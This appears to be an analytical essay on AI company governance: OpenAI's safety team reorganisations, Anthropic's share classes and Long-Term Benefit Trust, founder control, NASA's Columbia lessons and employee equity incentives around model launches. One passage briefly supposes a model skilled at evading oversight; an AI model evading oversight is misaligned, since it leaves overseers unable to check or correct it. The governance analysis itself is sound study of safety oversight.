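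Sam Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, a month earlier. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a much broader job than technical research on control. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". News reports often list Mission Alignment beside Superalignment as another disbanded safety team, which makes the closure sound more serious than it probably was.

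The July 2026 merger affected far more people. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A tester's bad news may therefore have to pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman, and any of the three could decide not to pass it on.

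In his memo, Chen also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly". The faster pace is a good reason to involve safety staff earlier, but also a reason to worry about having them report to the executive in charge of research. Chen doesn't run the product division, so he has less reason than a product chief to defend a launch date, but more reason to defend a training run or an internal experiment.

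Bad news can also travel outside this chain, through the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human ratings, to the committee. He should be harder to mislead about a test than a director without a technical background. But both bodies depend heavily on reports written by staff who work under Chen.

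The merger also came at an unsettled time. By mid-August Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former chair of the advisory group, had all left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes one source who saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. It also cites a *Wired* report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation. Even a sensible new structure can work badly for a few months if staff don't know who should hear their concerns.

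### The disputed end of Preparedness

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, among existing teams, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to other work at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

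An OpenAI spokesperson told both The Next Web and ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial on August 18.

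In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The *Financial Times* placed these people in existing teams, while OpenAI said they reported to Jain. Both could be right if those teams are part of her organisation. The newspaper may have called the change a closure because there was no longer a separate group with its own head, while OpenAI may have considered it the same team because the same people were doing the same work. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published a chart of its safety staff.

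OpenAI knows its own structure better than any newspaper, but a company preparing to go public has reason to avoid the word "disbanded". The newspaper had less at stake, though people who dislike a reorganisation are often the most willing to describe it to a reporter. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by naming the current head of Preparedness and giving the size of that person's team.

OpenAI had dispersed this work before. In April 2025, after Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness, it told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. By December it was advertising for a new head of preparedness within its Safety Systems organisation, offering a salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards. OpenAI may have learned that the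 dispersed work needed a coordinator, but it doesn't seem to have explained the change.

Even if OpenAI did close the team, someone was still assessing Astra's cyber capability in August. This doesn't show that the assessments were as good as before. To find that out, an outsider would need to know how many people did the tests before and after July, and how much time they had.

The old team supplied evidence for others to judge whether a model was critically dangerous, so The Next Web overstated its role in saying it had owned that judgement. The Next Web's other worry, that no single team now sees all of a model's risks together, is more serious. A model that is moderately good at hacking, biology and avoiding oversight may be more dangerous than any one specialist's report suggests. Jain or the advisory group could combine the reports, but Jain also has to run the rest of safety systems.

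Madry returned to OpenAI in October 2026. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had asked him to help work out how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. The same month, David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for major launches, resigned and criticised OpenAI's culture in *The Atlantic*. Madry's direct access to Pachocki may help safety staff more than a new team would, but they would lose that help if he left again.

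### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google put some of its responsible AI staff in a central department and others near the people who build its models. In January 2024 *Wired* reported that the company had split up Responsible Innovation, a team that checked projects against Google's AI principles, and moved some of its members to the trust and safety department. That April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that other responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

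Meta went further towards integration. *The Information* reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product team. Meta replied that those staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to its apps. Under the plan, product teams would usually get an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire. The reviews mostly covered privacy and harm to users rather than dangerous model capabilities, but they show a weakness of extreme integration, because the people who want to launch a feature also describe its risks.

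Microsoft cut the staff who worked most closely with its product teams. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply Microsoft's principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had hired more people for responsible AI work elsewhere in the company. Without practical help, product teams may not know how to follow a central office's rules.

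Anthropic also combines separate safety teams with safety staff who work nearer to model development. Some of its safety staff are close to the model builders, and research leadership reviewed their findings on Claude Mythos Preview. The Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, has been part of the Anthropic Institute since March 2026, under Jack Clark, a co-founder who doesn't run model training.

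Jared Kaplan is in much the same position as Glaese because he is both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, but OpenAI's merger has attracted more criticism. Critics may trust Anthropic's founders more, or may be reacting to how often OpenAI has reorganised. Neither would make it easier for an Anthropic researcher to tell Kaplan that a model he helped develop isn't ready.

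### The Columbia accident

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on February 1, hot gas entered through the damaged area and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

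During the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, engineers made three requests for images of the wing, which foam had damaged during launch, but managers did not obtain any. The managers wanted evidence that the damage was serious, and the engineers needed the images to provide it. The investigators noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it was safe. AI testers face a similar reversal when executives fix a launch date before the tests have finished.

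NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings but didn't challenge the managers' conclusions. The investigators blamed this partly on reporting lines and budgets. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't do its own detailed analysis. One manager represented both the programme and the Johnson Space Center on safety, which made it unclear whom he was acting for. The report recommended that NASA headquarters directly control and fund the programme's safety organisation. It also called for an independent engineering authority that would verify launch readiness and have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

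After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work. NASA created the office at headquarters but didn't give it direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a head of safety who reports to the chief executive while leaving research leaders in charge of the safety testers' pay and computers.

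The accident also partly supports integration. The engineers who worried about the foam knew the shuttle well, while the official safety staff contributed little. If the safety staff had been more independent but no better informed, they might have had nothing useful to add. This suggests that an independent safety team at an AI company needs its own computing power and people who can train and study models themselves.

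The comparison has limits. NASA had flown the shuttle 112 times before and had seen foam strikes on many of those flights, and investigators could test whether foam would break a wing panel by firing it at one. AI testers, by contrast, often disagree about what counts as dangerous, and the next model may behave differently from the last. Although NASA had a tight schedule for building the International Space Station, it had no rival that could take its customers if an independent authority delayed a launch.

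The investigators were also judging NASA's safety organisation in hindsight. Under much the same organisation, NASA had flown 87 missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia*'s last flight without losing a crew. The investigators' explanation is convincing, but one disaster can't show how much an independent authority would have reduced the risk.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often make business teams responsible for managing their own risks, and have independent staff check them. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, calls its version the Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and manage the risks of their own work. The second is risk specialists, who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the whole system works and reports to the board, so that managers can't easily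 suppress its findings.

Jonas Schuett applied an earlier version of the three lines model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He placed research and product teams in the first line. He argued that the model could reveal gaps in responsibility, such as a danger that each team thinks another is testing, and could help the board oversee managers by giving it information that doesn't come from them. He relied on reasoning and on practice in other industries because there was little evidence from AI companies.

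At OpenAI, Glaese is now responsible for people in both of the first two lines. This doesn't necessarily violate the model, because the institute's 2020 version lets companies blend those roles, but internal audit must remain independent of management. OpenAI doesn't appear to have described internal auditors examining its safety tests. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but at an AI company that lists there, the auditors might spend most of their time on the company's accounts.

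The three lines of defence model has a mixed record in banking, where it is most familiar. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the bankers who brought in revenue. A safety tester who tries to delay an important AI model could easily lack that status too, whichever line she is in.

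AI safety work also fits the three lines poorly. A researcher who invents a safeguard is helping to build the product, but the company may also need her to judge whether it works, because few other people understand it. An auditor can usually check a bank's accounts against established standards. At an AI company, she could confirm that staff ran every test they had promised, but might have no standard for deciding whether those tests were good enough.

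Outside evaluators could do some of an internal auditor's work. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. Anthropic has agreed to give METR "employee-like access", though staff are not supposed to share details of its models' architecture. These evaluators don't depend on a research manager for promotion, but the company can still limit what the public learns from them. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

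## How founders, trusts and investors control the company

The board has authority over everyone who handles a tester's warning, and its members depend on the people who elect them. Several AI companies have separated the right to elect directors from ownership. Anthropic's shares, for example, have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, but the public investors who buy them can't outvote the company's founders.

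### Profits, votes and board seats

An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits, a vote on matters put to all shareholders, such as a merger, and a say in choosing directors. A company can split these rights by creating classes of shares. Someone whose shares carry only the claim on profits may get rich from a launch but can't order one. The power to replace the directors, who supervise the chief executive, can belong to someone who earns nothing from the launch.

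Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | General shareholder votes | Choice of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the total | A say in the minority of seats |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters | No general right |
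| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | No | 50.1% of the total, from one share | Normally decides the minority of seats |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Generally none | Elects and removes the majority |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares, or 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that the board may give the fund up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half. The fund can't vote for faster releases, but it gains if they raise the share price.

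### Four founders and 1,004 votes

The Class F share doesn't have a fixed number of votes. It has however many are needed to make up 50.1% of the total. If Class A has 1,000 votes, Class F has:

1,000 × 50.1 / 49.9 ≈ 1,004

The founders can therefore win by four votes even if every Class A shareholder opposes them. Selling more shares to the public doesn't change this. If Anthropic issues enough stock to give Class A 1,500 votes, Class F's votes rise to about 1,506.

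The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use this share, with one vote each. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. When a majority is enough, four founders can direct all 1,004 votes against the wishes of the other three and of every public shareholder. Dario Amodei therefore needs three others to agree with him. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

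If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a merger, while Class A shareholders vote 600 to 400 in favour. Class F then adds about 602 votes for the merger and 402 against, and it passes.

The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding after the listing at 3.2% of Class A, or 1.6% of all votes. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61% of the general vote. That figure is slightly too high, because the holdings include options and shares not yet delivered.

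Founders can give up most of this wealth without losing their votes in Founder LLC. Mint reports that a founder keeps that vote until giving up more than 98% of the shares held at the listing. If all seven gave up 98%, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still decide most shareholder votes. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, which is below the 98% threshold.

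### The directors the founders can't choose

The 1,004 votes don't count when the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects its directors. Before the listing, the trust filled four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Even if the founders won every general shareholder vote, most of the board could still disagree with them.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose "at key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors, so investors and founders cannot ordinarily vote them out.

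In October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair. Trustees can pick a sensible director without understanding a test of a model's hacking skills. But someone on the board has to understand the test well enough to notice when the chief executive's summary leaves something out.

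The board's safety and risk committee has two members, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience may be useful because drug companies have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. Neither man has a background in AI research.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. Even then he might stay on the board, because the founders' votes can elect him to one of the other seats.

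*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the rules in early October, before the listing. The trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had filled only three of its four seats. Its directors therefore made up half of a six-member board, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz suspects that the founders will largely run the company. Trustees who are slow to use their powers would produce much the same result, without the founders having to defeat the trust.

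The trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives its directors time to object before the model leaves the company. But the trust doesn't set strategy or manage daily work. Launching a model that runs on the company's own servers also doesn't clearly count as a transfer.

### Can founders and employees override the trust?

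Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. His summary doesn't give the required vote, and press coverage doesn't seem to give an exact threshold either.

Employees would have a part in this through their Class E shares. Anthropic says these shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. These descriptions could all fit a rule that founders need employees' consent to change the trust's powers, but none of them establishes that such a rule exists.

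If a simple majority of employee votes were enough, popular founders could probably win a dispute with trustees whom most employees have never met. If the threshold were 85%, a fairly small group of worried staff could protect the trust. The result would also depend on whether each employee had one vote or senior people had more.

Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. According to loops, converting Class T shares into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. He suspected that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained another route. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. The worry behind that argument is reasonable, since trustees who choose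 their own successors could make bad decisions for years.

If Mowshowitz is right, people who work at Anthropic now hold at least part of the power to override the trust. They know more about the company's models than investors do, but if they used that power, they would be overruling the body meant to supervise their bosses.

### When fewer than three founders remain

The founders' voting power has no fixed end date, but it depends on enough of them remaining eligible members of Founder LLC. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about a year and a half. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

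A rule replaces the founders' power once few of them are left, but control could become much more concentrated before then. Four of seven founders must agree, whereas two are enough if only three remain. Those two could be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and they could then exercise all of the founders' power.

After Class F ends, Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decide general matters. Class T can continue, so the trust would then be the most powerful owner, although it has no claim on profits. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms. Since only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, a new investor couldn't replace all the shareholders' directors at one meeting. If the trust's share also ended, directors would still have to follow the company's public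 benefit purpose.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives its nonprofit more formal power than Anthropic gives its trust. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of that company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since raised more money, which has probably reduced the foundation's and Microsoft's percentages. But the foundation's right to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

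The foundation becomes richer when the company does, which creates a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees avoid by having no financial stake in Anthropic. Delaying a valuable model could reduce the money the foundation has for its planned charitable work, such as medical research. The foundation also had nearly the same directors as the company when the restructuring took effect. People who sit on both boards are well informed, but as foundation directors they are unlikely to replace themselves on the company's board over a launch they approved.

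The terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted give safety a stronger legal position at OpenAI than at Anthropic. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, while Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and its foundation can replace the whole board, so it is hard to defend the claim in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's public benefit status is "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation.

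An observer quoted in Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI found that its structure made a stock-market listing difficult and asked the attorneys general to modify these terms. Altman received no shares in the restructuring, so he has no block of votes to use if the directors turn against him, as they briefly did in 2023.

### Meta, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, can win any ordinary shareholder vote on his own. He has about 60% of the votes through shares with extra voting power, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*. If he opposed a proposal for outside safety reviews and 90% of the other votes supported it, it would get only about 36% of the total. Zuckerberg also chooses Meta's AI leaders. In 2024 he publicly committed the company to models that anyone could download,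 and outside shareholders couldn't have forced him to change that policy.

Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Standard reports that SpaceX's share classes give him significant voting power, and he is also its chief executive. He can decide on a release himself, with little risk that shareholders will remove him for it. By contrast, Anthropic's founders can use their votes only if four of the seven agree, although they have worked together for years and may seldom disagree.

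Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure after years of negotiation. In 2023 Alphabet merged the laboratory with Google's other main AI research group and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. DeepMind's staff had no shareholder vote on either decision. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, so together they could ultimately choose the board that supervises the laboratory's managers.

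DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. Press reports from early 2025, citing Chinese company records, put his stake in DeepSeek at about 84%, though the ownership may have changed in the nearly two years since. Because the fund's money meant that DeepSeek didn't need outside investors in its early years, Liang could give models away without explaining to anyone how this would make a profit. Chinese regulators can also constrain him, and ownership records would not show this.

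### Influence without votes

The founders' votes don't provide the money Anthropic needs to meet its spending commitments. By the end of September the company had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and four quarters like that would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due over the same period. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the company expects another $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

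If the $70 billion due under these contracts is spread evenly over the year, Anthropic owes about $8 billion during a six-week delay like the one to its pretraining, whether or not it has a new model to sell. The company doesn't lose that much by waiting, because customers keep paying for older models. But executives can see the bill for unused computers much more easily than they can estimate the harm that another six weeks of work might prevent.

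Computing costs can quickly change the company's financial position. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power.

Several suppliers are investors too. Google sells Anthropic computing power, owns non-voting shares in it and competes with it through DeepMind. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares at the listing price. A supplier in this position can influence Anthropic without threatening anyone, because Anthropic's managers know that they will need more chips next year and that the supplier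 can decide which customers get scarce ones first.

A supplier that has built data centres for Anthropic also depends on the company to keep paying for them, so it may prefer a delayed model to a disaster that bankrupts its customer. Anthropic uses several competing suppliers, which should make it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could afford a short delay. Its main difficulty is that it has promised to spend far more than it has.

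Investors can also attach conditions to their money. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank couldn't elect OpenAI's directors, but the $20 billion at stake was a large incentive to restructure, and probably one of several reasons OpenAI did.

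Investors without votes can also sell their shares. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay for acquisitions. Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its public benefit status, but the shares rose by more than 30% on the first day of trading. Investors may approve of the company's caution, or they may expect the founders to release profitable models despite it.

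### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic's founders argue that they need protection from shareholders because careful decisions may cost money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warns investors its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". That promise would be much harder to keep if investors could remove him after two bad quarters.

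However, the trust already provides much of this protection. It elects most of the board, so outside investors couldn't replace a majority of directors even if the founders had no Class F share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first draft of Anthropic's filing didn't include the share and that a later amendment added it. The safety argument for Class F therefore depends on what protection it adds beyond the trust's.

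The founders' voting majority lets them block an unwanted merger, and a rival or government that wanted Anthropic's models couldn't get control of the company just by buying shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* cites Anthropic's own warning that the structure makes it harder to take over the company or remove its directors. The founders might also use their votes to defend the trust if investors tried to weaken it through a general shareholder vote.

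The same votes protect the founders when they are wrong. If shareholders thought Anthropic was releasing models too quickly and all voted for an outside audit, four founders could defeat the proposal by 1,004 votes to 1,000. Meta illustrates this risk. According to The Straits Times, it agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg could ignore their warnings, though a vote wouldn't necessarily have prevented the harm.

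The founders have their own reasons to move fast. At the first day's price of $111.50, each founder's shares and options were worth roughly $26 billion, and each would still have about $5 billion after giving away 80%. Money may not be the main reason. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Founders who believe a less careful company would otherwise win can sincerely argue for an early launch on safety grounds.

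Anthropic's record can't settle the argument yet. The company restricted Claude Mythos Preview and delayed pretraining before the founders had their special votes, so those votes can't explain either decision. In February, when the trust already existed, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trust may have thought the change was sensible, but its existence didn't guarantee that the company would keep the pledge.

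Studies of founder control don't help much either. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class lagged slightly. These returns give investors a reason to tolerate founder control, but they don't show that the companies were careful about harm to other people. Popular products may also explain the returns, since they may make it easier for a company to sell shares with weak voting rights.

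Founder control seems to protect better against investors than against unsafe releases. It only makes it easier for founders who are already cautious to stay that way. At Anthropic, the trust is the more important safeguard, provided its trustees appoint directors to their board seats and the founders can't easily override them. Publishing the override threshold in plain language would help outsiders judge how easy an override would be.

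Shareholders' one remaining legal route is to sue under Delaware law if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. They need a large enough holding, and in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if a model the company released has harmed them.

### How an owner reaches a launch decision

An owner who doesn't also run the company has to influence a launch through the people and plans that shape it.

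Appointments are the most formal means of control. In the invented dispute, the founder would need far longer than three weeks to replace the directors, then the chief executive and then the head of safety, so the power to appoint would hardly affect the launch except as a threat. But it could determine who takes part in disputes over the next ten launches.

Anthropic's founders rarely need to take this route because they already hold many of the relevant jobs. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve releases, and Tom Brown is responsible for computing power. Their special votes would matter more if the board tried to remove them from those jobs. The trust holds none of these jobs, so it depends on directors who hear about a model from the founders' staff.

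A board can quickly influence releases by setting targets, without mentioning any particular model. If it rewards the chief executive for doubling revenue, she passes the target to the head of product, who needs a new model by the end of the quarter to meet it. The safety team then gets a deadline that looks like an ordinary planning decision, and the testers may never learn that it started with an owner. The board could also make part of the chief executive's pay depend on finishing agreed tests before launch, which would give her a reason to defend the testers' schedule.

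Budget decisions have the longest-lasting effect. If the board approves contracts for computing power assuming that revenue will triple, product teams have to find that revenue for years afterwards. A later board can't easily cancel the contracts, even though it can replace the chief executive in a day. An owner who cares about safety would therefore have to question the spending plan well before anyone trains the model. They could also reserve part of the new computing power for safety tests, so that testers don't have to compete with paying customers for it.

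Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Rzeczpospolita notes that they were its first frontier models since Amodei called in September for a slower pace. Anthropic said the models had passed rigorous safety tests and that it had built new tools to evaluate and monitor them. The timing must have suited anyone selling shares, but there seems to be no public evidence that the founders, the trust or an investor asked for that date. They may not have needed to ask, since everyone who planned the launch knew the listing date.

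## How shares affect what employees do

Many of the people who prepared Anthropic's models for release in November owned shares in the company or were due to receive them. These employees lose money if a delay lowers the company's value, or if they resign or are dismissed before their shares vest. Most would probably lose less from a delayed launch than from losing their unvested shares.

### From a grant to cash

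Companies often give new employees a grant, which is a promise of shares or options. An option is the right to buy a share at the strike price, a price set on the grant date, so it pays off only if the shares rise above that price. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* reports that Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier had an average strike price of 52 cents. At the listing price of $83, someone with 10,000 of these options would gain about $825,000 before tax.

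Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell their vested shares, and the company sets the rules. OpenAI has made employees wait two years before selling and limited how much each could sell. In its sale of late 2024, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company guaranteed former employees only $2 million in sales. An employee thinking of resigning over a launch therefore had to consider how many shares she would forfeit and whether she could sell the ones she kept.

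After a company lists its shares, employees can see the price every day but often can't sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a lock-up as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, so that insiders don't sell everything at once. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The founders can't sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

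After those two opportunities, most employees will need a written plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading. For example, a tester who learns about a dangerous fault weeks before investors do can't quickly sell her shares before the news gets out. The rule also lets executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly, which could help testers hear about problems in other teams. But employees with a planned sale still have a reason to hope that bad news comes out after it.

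### How much employees own and have sold

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, or about $6 billion in total (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Fore also puts the cost at 46.2% of annual revenue, which implies a plausible revenue of about $13 billion. A typical employee may have received much less than $1.5 million, since enormous grants to a few researchers could raise the average.

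In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, for a combined $2.25 billion, or roughly a third of the total. The others averaged about $8 million. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million because investors wanted more shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

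All three articles take their main figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, so they don't independently confirm one another. 李's *IPO前再套现* dates the $6.6 billion sale to October 2024. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI raised the same amount from investors that month.

李 also reports that OpenAI completed another sale, of about $7 billion, in August 2026. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* counted at least eight earlier sales in five years, from which employees received more than $9 billion. The August sale brings the total to about $16 billion. Anthropic held its first sale in May 2025 and another in early 2026.

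Anthropic's listing then gave its employees' shares a public price. Mediafax, citing the company's filing, reports that people with options had paper gains of about $119 billion on September 30, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion depended mostly on their staying at the company. Anthropic had grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300, so more than four in five had worked there for less than two years and probably still had most of their first grant to earn.

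Estimates of how many Anthropic employees became rich differ. 24 часа's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* cites an estimate by Hill, a firm that tracks private shares, that about 5,100 employees had holdings worth more than $1 million and up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. Mediafax cites another firm's estimate that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Both articles say about 600 people had more than $100 million.

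These fortunes depend more on when people joined than on how senior they are. In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job organising leaders' schedules and expenses, with shares as a large part of the pay. Whoever took it may now own shares worth more than those of an executive who joined this year. The employee who would lose the most by resigning might therefore have no part in deciding what the company releases.

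### An employee with $10 million in shares

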